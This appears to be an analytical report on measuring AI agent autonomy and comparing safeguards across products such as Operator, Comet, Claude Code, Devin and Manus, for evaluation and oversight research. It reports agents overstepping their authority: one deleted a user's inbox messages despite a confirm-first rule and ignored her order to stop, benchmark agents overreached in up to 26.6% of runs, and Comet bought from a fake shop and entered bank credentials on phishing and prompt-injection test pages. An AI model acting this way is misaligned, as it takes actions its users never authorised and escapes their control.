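### Reading the code

An agent's code can settle some questions that its documents leave open. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, without running any of them. They looked at five attributes and gave each a low, middle or high level of autonomy:

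- **Actions:** whether the agent can only talk, use a fixed set of tools, or run any code it writes.
- **Environment:** whether it works under tight limits, inside an isolated container, or directly on the computer.
- **Orchestration:** whether the exchanges between agents follow a fixed plan, vary up to a limit, or have no set end.
- **Human involvement:** whether the agent consults the user at every step, only about when to stop, or never.
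- **Observability:** whether users get a dashboard or explanations, only logs, or nothing.

Each score depends on particular settings in the code. For human involvement, the rater checks the "human_input_mode" setting, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". But an agent set to "always" may still carry on after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. OpenClaw could once do something similar, running a command after nobody answered the approval request.

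Eight of the ten applications scored high on actions, and seven scored high on human involvement, meaning that at least some of their agents worked without consulting the user. Most developers had kept AutoGen's defaults, but one application, Composio, consistently overrode them to run code outside the protective container. This supports treating the choice of defaults as an important decision, since people who build on a framework tend to keep them.

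Three researchers scored the applications, and Cihon and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, so a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions. If chance agreement were 50% (an invented figure), these values would correspond to 82% and 65% observed agreement. The raters had trouble with actions because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other software. The low agreement on actions is a serious weakness, since most people would first want to know what an agent can do.

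The method would have worked well on OpenClaw, whose early documentation described approval rules that did not apply while the sandbox was off. Outsiders can also inspect Browser Use and Codex, which have public code, but not Manus or Comet.

Code inspection would have worked badly on Operator even with full access, because OpenAI had trained the model to ask before consequential actions, and trained behavior doesn't appear in the code as a setting. Feng and colleagues make a related objection, that code doesn't show how the agent and the user interact. Cihon and colleagues accept much of this. They ask whether an agent that seeks approval after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click, and their scale doesn't settle the question.

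### Running the same tasks on each product

An agent may also fail to follow a written rule. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

Testers can find missing and needless confirmation prompts directly by giving every product the same orders, emails and deletions and counting the prompts. In a test with 20 consequential actions and 400 harmless ones, an agent that asks before all 420 has a confirmation recall (the share of consequential actions it asks about) of 100%, but its needless prompt rate (the share of harmless actions it asks about) is also 100%. An agent that asks before 18 of the 20 and eight of the 400 has a recall of 90% and a needless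 prompt rate of 2%. Most people would prefer the second agent, even though it ranks lower on recall alone.

Both rates depend on someone's judgment of which actions an agent should ask about, and people disagree about that. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer science students labeled 156 short scenarios with one of four responses: act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. All three agreed on only 79 scenarios.

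Written guidelines can still leave unclear whether an agent should ask for approval. The scoring rules in *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of people and agents working together, call for approval before payments and deletions, but they also penalize asking again within a task the user has already authorized. If a user tells an agent to buy a particular pair of shoes at a particular price, the rules could be read as either requiring a prompt at checkout or penalizing it. A fair test would publish results under both readings.

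Testers also have to watch what an agent does rather than ask it what it would do. Pochampally gave ten models 48 of the scenarios twice, first as a proposed action to judge and then as a task to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often when carrying out the task. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, although when judging it had been the least likely of the ten to approve an action the students would have held back.

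The two settings differed in several ways, including that nobody mentioned permission in the second, so Pochampally can't say what caused the drop. In separate tests with written rules about when to ask, three of the models made the right decision at least 97% of the time. Startups that build on a lab's model can probably get much stricter behavior from it with a clear rule, so they are partly responsible if their agent seldom asks.

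Small changes in wording also affected the results. When Pochampally presented the same decision in five equivalent formats, Claude Opus 4.8's rate of going ahead changed by at most 4.2 percentage points, but GPT-OSS-20B's changed by 52.5. Which of two products ranks higher could therefore depend on the wording, so testers should use several versions.

Another difficulty is that a warning sign may appear long before the agent acts. In *SEAM* (2026), researchers copied the exact state of an agent that had reached the last page of a task. One copy continued as normal, and the other first had to answer whether the action should go ahead. The question reduced harmful confirmations by 17 to 27 points when the warning sign was on that page, but changed almost nothing when the agent had read the sign several steps earlier, in an email. A test with only suspicious checkout pages would therefore make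 most agents look safer than they are.

Agents also need to ask users for information, not just permission. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, the best agent asked for just 44.3% of the facts that only the user could provide. A shopping agent might confirm every purchase but never ask for the user's shoe size. Testers should count requests for information separately, because the L3 role of consultant depends on them and confirmation recall does not measure them.

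Recall can also undervalue a review at the end. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most agents of the time worked from start to finish and left the user to inspect the result. Such an agent would score close to zero on recall. That score would be fair for an agent that sends emails but misleading for Devin, whose pull requests are reviewed before the code takes effect.

AuthorizationBench, described by Pochampally, may be the closest existing template for a product test. It has 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which agents exceeded their authority. Its developers ran four models in three *harnesses*, the software that surrounds a model and turns it into an agent, and the agents overstepped in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. A comparison of labs and startups also needs to vary the harness separately from the model, since the harness is the part a startup builds. But AuthorizationBench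 counts only overreach, so an agent that constantly asked for permission would score well.

### What people do with Claude Code

Tests like these show how a product behaves when a researcher uses it. The main evidence on other users comes from the study Anthropic published in February 2026. Anthropic timed each Claude Code turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

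Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median Claude Code turn barely changed from about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Claude Code therefore looks like a tool that people watch closely if judged by the median, but like one they leave unattended if judged by the 99.9th percentile.

The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people went back from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Neither change affects what Claude Code permits, so turn length can fall even if the rules don't get stricter.

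Experienced users turned on full automatic approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Closer monitoring may not explain all of the extra interruptions. Anthropic concedes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more interruptions anyway.

Claude also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of the pauses it started, and asked for approval before an action in only 11%. Counting only permission prompts would miss most of these pauses.

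Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message) from its API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where mistakes may be harder to notice.

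The 73% is an estimate because Claude did the labeling. Anthropic checked some of the labels by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but sometimes detected a human who wasn't there. The 73% is therefore an upper limit, though it could also miss people, since a customer's staff may review the agent's work in a system Anthropic can't see.

### Why usage figures can't rank companies

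All of these figures come from one company, Anthropic. It reports that it has since extended its research to about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, but the larger sample still covers only one product, and there are no figures from other products to compare it with.

Even with equivalent figures from other companies, comparisons could mislead, because the rates depend on who uses each product. Suppose two companies sell identical coding agents, and at both, new users turn on full automatic approval in 20% of sessions and experienced users in 40%. If new users account for 80% of sessions at the first company and 20% at the second, the overall rates are 24% and 36%. The second company would seem to grant 50% more autonomy, though the products are the same.

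The mix of tasks also distorts the figures. Software engineering made up nearly half of the API tool calls, and programmers can test an agent's work before anyone relies on it. Agents from a company whose customers mostly book travel would take more irreversible actions even if the company's rules were stricter. The API sample also counts calls rather than agents, so an agent that edits 500 files has 500 times the weight of one that sends a single email.

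Product changes can also break a time series. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, many people stopped approving actions by hand without deciding to. The drop in manual approvals at that date would reflect Anthropic's choice more than a change in users' trust. For a study of launches, though, that break would be more informative than the years of smooth data around it.

Usage data is most useful for showing whether a default matters in practice. If nearly everyone turns a safeguard off, the developer's strict launch setting protects few people. Anthropic later found, for example, that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

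### How much harm the safeguards stop

Yan's study of permissions measured protection directly. It had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the assistant had been given. The other seven went beyond them, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan calculated two rates:

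overreach blocked = overreaching actions blocked ÷ all overreaching actions

required work completed = required actions carried out ÷ all required actions

The second rate is there because a product that blocked everything would score 100% on the first. Yan reports the two rates side by side, without merging them.

Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that overreached. In another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached, so its confirmation recall for overreach was 100%. Participants in this group still blocked only 53.9% of the overreaching actions and approved the rest. Both groups completed more than 94% of the required work.

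A third group wrote its own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They blocked about 40% of the overreach, the lowest share of the three groups, mostly because they approved overreaching actions when asked. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison is not fully randomized. All three groups reported a lot of control, which suggests that satisfaction surveys are a poor substitute for counting how much overreach users block.

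Yan's participants did far better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants read descriptions in everyday language, and more than a third of the actions they saw were overreach. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous shell command among many routine ones, and nobody had told them to look for it. Some of the overreach in Yan's study was also barely harmful. Almost 90% of the people asked to approve each action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many would presumably have welcomed the call. The rate at which people catch an agent's mistakes varies, so a test has to measure it for each kind of product.

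Suppose an agent attempts 50 harmful actions. At the 92% confirmation recall OpenAI reported for Operator, 46 of them would trigger a prompt. The table compares two kinds of reviewer with an automated check, using the rates from Anthropic's Claude Code experiment.

| Safeguard | Harmful actions reviewed | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, with perfect reviewers | 46 | 46 |
| Prompts, with reviewers who catch 13.6% | 46 | About 6 |
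| Automated check that catches 89% | 50 | About 44 |

The rates come from different products and different kinds of action, so the example can't show whether Operator was safer than Claude Code. It shows only that prompting a user is not the same as preventing harm. With the weaker reviewers, raising recall from 92% to 100% would stop less than one more harmful action. To match the automated check, reviewers would have to catch about 97% of the harmful actions they saw.

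How two products rank can depend on the measure. An agent whose approval prompts people ignore leaves the user formally in charge but stops only 6 of 50 harmful actions. An agent with an automated check has more autonomy because it hardly involves the user, yet it stops 44 of the 50 and so does less harm.

### A fairer test

A fair comparison would report several measures for each product instead of a single score, including the range of levels, confirmation recall, the needless prompt rate, how long the agent can work unattended, what it can reach, and the share of harmful actions stopped. Pochampally found that measures of this kind can be nearly unrelated. Across ten models, agreement with the students' labels had almost no correlation with how often a model went ahead with the proposed action when it had the tools (a rank correlation of 0.115, on a scale from −1 to 1). Ten models are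 too few for a firm conclusion, but if the measures are unrelated, an average of them mostly reflects the weights chosen.

A comparison should include only products of the same type. A shopping agent reaches a checkout in many of its tasks and a coding agent almost never does, so a difference in how often they prompt for approval would mainly reflect the difference between shopping and programming. Comet belongs with Claude for Chrome and ChatGPT's browser agents, and Devin and Replit Agent belong with Codex and Claude Code. OpenClaw's nearest counterparts are the desktop versions of ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork.

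Testers should score the launch default and the most permissive setting separately. At launch, Claude Code required approval for almost every command, but one option removed all the prompts, so an average of the two scores would describe neither setting. The most permissive setting shows what the developer was prepared to let a determined user do.

The prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs had some of these features, since it covered Claude Code and Codex with automated review and with the safeguards off. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to the browser through the same software, which made the comparison more even but left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. That was reasonable for comparing models, but a test of products would have to use each one as customers get it, including the parts that make the comparison less even.

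The tasks would run on new accounts with mock shops and inboxes, so that mistakes could do no real damage. Some tasks would contain a harmful step, with the warning sign sometimes on the last page and sometimes much earlier. Testers would need many tasks to measure recall precisely. If an agent asks before 46 of 50 consequential actions, its true recall could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. With 607 tasks, as in OpenAI's test, the same rate would narrow the range to about 90% to 94%.

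Different people should score the developer's caution, without knowing the autonomy results. A rater who has just watched an agent spend money without asking will probably judge the company's safety testing more harshly. The caution raters would see only evidence from outside the five design choices, with company names removed where possible. The researchers should also choose in advance which measure will decide whether autonomy is linked to caution, because five measures at two settings give ten chances to find a link. Even if no link existed, ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of producing at least one result that looked significant at the 5% level.

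### Retired products and small numbers

Researchers can no longer run this test on the products as they launched. OpenAI replaced Operator's original model after four months and later withdrew the product, along with ChatGPT agent and Atlas. Comet and Manus have changed their approval rules since launch. A researcher can still count the prompts in today's versions, but the counts would reflect the defaults of late 2026, after several developers had copied safeguards from one another.

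Old versions of open-source products can still be tested, at least partly. Someone could install OpenClaw as it was in January 2026, though perhaps not with the model its users had then. Including such tests would bias the comparison, because old versions of hosted products could be judged only from their documents and reviews. Coding each product's documents is the only measure that covers every past launch. For future launches, testers could run the tasks on release day and keep the recordings.

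The other obstacle is the number of products. The usual way to test whether less caution goes with more autonomy is to rank the products on both and calculate Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Here *d* is the difference between a product's two ranks and *n* is the number of products. With eight products, ρ must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. If the two rankings matched except that two products four places apart were swapped, ρ would be 0.62, which is not significant. A real but moderate link would usually go undetected, so a result below 0.74 would not show that caution and autonomy are unrelated.

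Matching products by type leaves even fewer to compare. Four products can be ranked in 24 orders, so two rankings would agree perfectly by chance one time in 24 and be exact opposites equally often. A two-sided test counts both outcomes, so even perfect agreement would have a p-value of 2 in 24, or about 8%, and miss the 5% level. For a group that small, reporting how far apart the products are, such as 18 prompts out of 20 against three, is more useful than testing whether the difference is significant.

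## The launches side by side

The table below relies on documents and early reviews, the only evidence available for every past launch. It gives each product's default settings at release, except for Replit Agent, Browser Use and OpenClaw, whose entries describe a later date with better records. "Unknown" marks a point that public sources don't settle. "None found" in the last column means the developer had published no safety results for the agent, though it may have run tests.

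| Product and date | Where the agent ran | What it asked about first | Takeover | Unattended execution | Permission scope | Safety evaluation of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin, March 2024 | Sandbox | Nothing at each step; the user reviewed the finished code | Unknown | Yes | Projects and accounts the customer connected | None found |
| Claude computer use, October 2024 | Any computer the developer chose | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Unknown |
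| Operator, January 2025 | OpenAI's cloud browser | Orders, emails, deletions | For passwords, card numbers and CAPTCHAs | Partly; paused on sensitive sites if the user left | Sites the user logged in to, except blocked ones | System card |
| Deep research, February 2025 | OpenAI's cloud | Details of the report the user wanted | None described | Yes, for 5 to 30 minutes | Open web and uploaded files | System card, 23 days later |
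| Claude Code, February 2025 | User's computer | File edits and most commands | Not applicable | No | Project folder; more with approval | Unknown |
| Manus, March 2025 | A cloud computer for each task | Unknown | For passwords and CAPTCHAs | Yes | Open web, uploaded files, any program it installed | None found |
| Codex (cloud version), May 2025 | OpenAI's cloud | Nothing at each step; the user reviewed the result | Unknown | Yes | Project code, offline by default | System card |
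| Comet, July 2025 | User's own browser | Apparently nothing | None found | Yes; no pauses found | Every account open in the browser | None found |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI's cloud computer | Purchases, emails, permission changes | Yes | Scheduled tasks; paused on sensitive sites if the user left | Logged-in sites and connected apps; restricted terminal | System card |
| Replit Agent, as of July 2025 | Replit's cloud | Design preferences, but not database commands | Unknown | Unknown | The app's code and live database | Unknown |
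| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | User's own browser | Purchases, publishing, sharing personal data | Unknown | Unknown | Sites the user chose, except blocked ones | Results of attack tests |
| Atlas, October 2025 | User's own browser | Many important actions | Yes | Partly; paused on some sensitive sites | Logged-in sites, but no files, other apps or saved passwords | No system card of its own |
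| Browser Use, as of December 2025 | Wherever the deployer ran it | Nothing | None; users could pause or stop it | Yes | Whatever the deployer connected | None found |
| OpenClaw, as of January 2026 | User's computer | Nothing in practice | Not applicable | Yes, including runs it started itself | The whole computer and connected accounts | Unknown |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Virtual machine on the user's Mac | Significant actions | Unknown | Users could queue tasks | Chosen folders and connected services | Unknown |
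| ChatGPT Work, July 2026 | User's desktop and OpenAI's cloud browser | Going beyond its workspace, including internet use | Unknown | Yes, on a schedule or after an event | Workspace files, connected apps, public websites | Results on data theft only |

### Three matched pairs

Operator is a web-shopping agent and OpenClaw is a personal assistant, so comparing them mostly shows the differences between two types of product. For a fairer comparison, the next table takes three pairs of similar products and shows which product in each pair gave its agent more freedom.

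| Design choice | Operator and Manus | Atlas and Comet | Claude Code and Devin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation prompts | Probably Manus | Comet | Devin |
| Takeover | No clear difference | Comet | Unknown |
| Sandbox | No clear difference | No clear difference | Claude Code |
| Unattended execution | Manus | Comet | Devin |
| Permission scope | Mixed | Comet | Claude Code, once the user approved |

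In all three pairs, the startup's agent worked alone more and probably asked less. Sandboxing and permission scope don't follow the same pattern.

**Operator and Manus.** According to Wong's *Assessing Manus*, Butterfly Effect introduced Manus on March 6, 2025. That was six weeks after OpenAI released Operator. Both agents worked on remote computers, so a mistake could not damage the user's laptop, and both let the user take over to type a password. They differed most in what they did when the user left. Operator paused if it had Gmail open, while Manus kept working even after the user closed the laptop.

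Butterfly Effect had published no rule on what Manus had to ask users about, but Manus also had less to ask about because it couldn't yet complete a purchase. OpenAI's Operator could spend the user's money, as the $31 egg order showed. Manus had more time alone and more tools than Operator. It could run commands and install programs, which Operator could not do in its browser.

Atlas and Comet are the closest match because both put an agent in a consumer's everyday browser. Apart from sandboxing, every difference in the table shows stronger safeguards in Atlas. OpenAI's launch help page, which Willison quoted, told users that the agent would ask before "many important actions" and that they could interrupt it or take over at any time. The agent could not use saved passwords or autofill data. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) reports that users could also choose,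 site by site, whether the agent worked logged in or logged out. For Comet, the AI Agent Index reports no observed approval requests and almost no way for users to take over.

Tests of Comet support that description. Nati Tal and Shaked Chen of Guardio Labs, a security company, tested the browser on a fake Walmart shop, a live phishing page imitating the bank Wells Fargo, and a page with hidden instructions. CyberInsider reports that Comet often went ahead without asking the user. It bought something from the fake shop and entered a bank username and password on the phishing page, according to Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers*.

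Three scenarios designed to trick an agent can't show how often Comet made such mistakes in ordinary use. The tests also didn't include Atlas, so they don't prove that its agent would have done better. But OpenAI blocked that agent's access to saved passwords and autofill data, which removes an easy way to hand such details to a fake site.

The gap narrowed in November 2025, when Perplexity announced approval prompts for Comet within weeks of the Atlas launch. Neither browser had its own system card. OpenAI had published one for ChatGPT agent three months before Atlas, but that agent worked in a remote browser that started without any of the user's logins.

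**Claude Code and Devin.** Claude Code asked before nearly every edit and command, while Devin asked for one review at the end. But Claude Code worked directly on the programmer's computer, with no built-in sandbox until October 2025, so a bad command could delete the programmer's own files. Devin worked in a sandbox, where a bad command would damage a disposable machine.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a proposal for how organizations should decide what to let agents do, gives a reason for Devin's freedom. It treats the changes an agent saves to a code repository as reversible, unlike the actions of an agent that controls an industrial chemical process. This reasoning covers Devin's code changes, but not what Devin did outside the code before the review.

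The result of this comparison depends heavily on using Claude Code as Devin's counterpart. The cloud version of Codex is more like Devin, since it also works alone in a remote sandbox and returns code for review. Between those two, the lab and the startup made nearly the same choice about prompts. Devin still had the wider permission scope, because it came with a web browser and Codex worked offline by default.

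### What the AI Agent Index found

Three pairs are too few to support a general claim, but the AI Agent Index offers a larger sample. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates and kept 30 that were public, general-purpose and usable without programming skills. Each also had to be prominent, for example by having at least 10,000 searches, 20,000 GitHub stars or a developer worth $1 billion. The figures below come from the May 2026 version of their paper, which covers 45 fields per agent up to December 31, 2025.

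The Index covers only three of the six startup products in this comparison: Manus, Comet and Browser Use. Devin and Replit Agent were candidates but did not make the final 30, and OpenClaw was about a month old at the cutoff. The Index also includes many companies that are neither labs nor startups, such as IBM, SAP and Salesforce. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google account for ten of the 30 entries.

Autonomy varied with the type of product:

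- The 12 chat agents generally operated at L1 to L3, with the user giving a new instruction after each turn.
- The five browser agents operated at L4 to L5.
- The 13 enterprise products, most of which let businesses build agents, operated at L1 to L2 while someone was designing an agent and at L3 to L5 once it was running.

These ranges are rough. Claude Code and ChatGPT agent both count as chat agents, but their individual entries reach L4. The paper names Comet and Browser Use as examples of browser agents that leave the user no role during a task, but the AI Agent Index website lists Browser Use as an enterprise product. The categories describe how people use a product more than what it can do, so OpenAI's two browsing agents, ChatGPT agent and Atlas, are in different categories.

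Approval prompts also varied by type of agent. Three command-line agents asked for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands, while four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, the best-known coding tools in the Index, all come from labs, so the Index can't show whether coding tools ask more often because of their type or because of who makes them.

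The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields, or 56%. The share was 66% for enterprise products, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. In an earlier version, summarized in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, browser agents had the highest share at 64%, followed by enterprise products at 63%. The order changed within three months, so the small difference between those two types is weak evidence that either discloses less. Chat agents had the lowest share in both versions.

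Only ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards, and all four come from labs. Of the 13 agents the Index identified as having the highest levels of autonomy, only these four disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Labs and other developers therefore differed more clearly in what they published than in how much autonomy they gave their agents.

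The count of four may be too high, since one passage in the paper puts the number of such cards at two, those for ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The entry for Claude Code cites the system card for the model Claude Opus 4.5, which has a section on the misuse of agents. That model came out months after Claude Code, so its card can't show what Anthropic had tested when Claude Code launched. The entry also lists blocked websites and purchase confirmations as safeguards, but these sound more like features of Anthropic's Chrome extension than of a coding tool.

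Staufer and colleagues found a documented sandbox for only nine of the 30 agents, mainly coding tools and browser agents. More agents probably had one. Manus had public information in only one safety field, apparently the one for incidents, since the researchers listed Manus among agents with reported security concerns. They seem to have recorded nothing about its sandbox, although Tizkova had described Manus's virtual computers in May 2025. The Index required specific details beyond general infrastructure, so the researchers may have found her account too thin. Willison (2026) also complains that companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

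The Index is also limited as evidence about launches. Its researchers coded documents without testing how the agents behaved, and they rated platforms for building agents at their most capable configuration. Claude Code similarly reached L4 only with automatic approval switched on, although its default at the time was to ask for approval. Ranking products by their highest level would therefore often mean comparing their loosest settings.

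### Where the division into labs and startups breaks down

The Index lists six enterprise products, from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Glean and n8n, whose agents can run without any human involvement once deployed. An incoming email or a change in a database is enough to start one.

This list includes both of the labs' enterprise products in the Index and four of the other 11. Two products are too few to show that labs are less strict, and the list seems incomplete because it omits HubSpot's Breeze, whose agents can also reach L5. HubSpot requires approval by default when a business sets up an agent's actions, but automatically triggered agents can work in the background without approval. Still, the list suggests that labs don't always keep a person involved.

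Some of the Index's evidence favors the labs. Four of the 30 agents had no documented way for a user to stop them, and none of the four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

On February 2, 2025, ten days after Operator, OpenAI also released an unattended consumer product, deep research, to Pro subscribers. *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes an agent that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report with citations. Users could leave and receive a notification when the report was ready. Manus offered much the same arrangement 32 days later.

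In one respect, OpenAI's deep research gave users less control than Manus did. Manus users could step in from the start, whereas deep research users could follow a summary of the agent's steps in a sidebar but couldn't interrupt the research to refine their request until February 2026.

Deep research could read the open web and user-uploaded files and run Python code in a sandbox. OpenAI contrasted this with Operator, which could "take real-world action". *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds a scale of what an agent can change to Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy. It describes read-only access as a workable basis for high autonomy, even in regulated settings. An agent that can't alter any records has little opportunity to take a harmful action.

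Reading still carries risks, and OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) lists prompt injection, privacy and hallucinations among them. A user who invests based on a false claim in a report can lose as much money as one whose agent places the wrong order.

Labs also supply the models behind most startup agents. Anthropic released Claude Code on February 24, 2025, and by default it asked the programmer before nearly every edit. Ten days later, Butterfly Effect launched Manus, which used Anthropic's Claude to work while its users were away, so Anthropic was earning money from unattended work that its own coding agent didn't allow by default. Fortune reported at the time that it was unclear how much Manus added to the models it was built on.

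The labs differ even less from the startups in their products for developers. Anthropic's computer use, like Browser Use, left most safeguards to the developers who built on it.

Launch comparisons also miss the agents that labs use internally, where labs reported unintended agent actions in 2026.

### Why the defaults differ

Product type explains more of these differences than any other factor. OpenAI made users watch Operator on sensitive sites, but ten days later it let them leave deep research running unattended. Its attitude to risk can hardly have changed that quickly, but deep research couldn't send or buy anything. OpenAI and Anthropic also both allowed coding agents to do more unattended work after moving them from the programmer's computer to a cloud sandbox. Product type can't explain the gap between Atlas and Comet, which are the same kind of product.

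Differences between the customers are a less convincing explanation. Programmers were best able to check an agent's work, but Claude Code asked them about nearly everything, while Manus and Replit Agent asked people who often couldn't read code about much less. Manus's founders had watched such people use Cursor and concluded that a prompt is useless to someone who can't judge it. Replit's developers may have reasoned the same way. This reasoning justifies removing the prompt only if something else, such as a sandbox, limits the damage, but Replit's agent had access to a live database.

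In two of the three pairs, the later product was stricter, even though the AI Agent Index reports that autonomy rose as releases accelerated in 2024 and 2025. Claude Code came almost a year after Devin, and Atlas came 15 weeks after Comet. Brave had published an attack on Comet in August, so OpenAI could see what had gone wrong before it launched Atlas. Some of OpenAI's apparent extra caution may therefore come from launching second.

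None of the companies has publicly given legal liability as its reason for a default, so the evidence that liability played a part is circumstantial. OpenAI was strictest when it ran the browser and dealt with the consumer itself. It left more to developers when it sold them Operator's model, and still more to businesses that built their own agents. Staufer and colleagues similarly found that consumer products across the industry tend to have built-in safeguards, while platforms for building agents offer them as options. Companies may want their customers to carry the legal risk. But the same pattern could arise without any concern about lawsuits, because a business knows better than OpenAI which of its emails an agent can safely answer.

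Competition gives newcomers a reason to launch early. An observer quoted by Fortune thought Manus hoped that "by being first, they can attract investors", even with an unfinished product. TIME quoted Or Eshed, chief executive of the security company LayerX, who expected the rush to add AI features to browsers to create new kinds of vulnerability. A startup also has to persuade people to leave a product they already use, and an agent that finishes the job alone is easier to advertise than one that keeps asking questions. But companies can compete without loosening their default safeguards, as OpenAI did when it entered the browser race with Atlas and kept its prompts.

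OpenAI said it restricted Operator out of caution. It described even ChatGPT agent's watch mode as a launch measure that it might later revisit. Caution also fits the differences between Atlas and Comet better than the alternatives do, because the two browsers had similar customers and competed in the same market. However, OpenAI's later start could also explain those differences.

A company's caution can also vary from one launch to the next. OpenAI published Operator's system card on the day of release but let Pro subscribers use deep research for 23 days before publishing that product's card. The day after deep research launched, OpenAI reported that it had tested the model and rated its risk as medium, and it did further testing before offering the product to more people. It published no separate card for Atlas. Perplexity paid an outside firm to attack Comet before release but let customers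 see the results only seven months after the launch. A single caution score for each company would hide these differences, so any test of whether caution affects autonomy has to score each launch separately.
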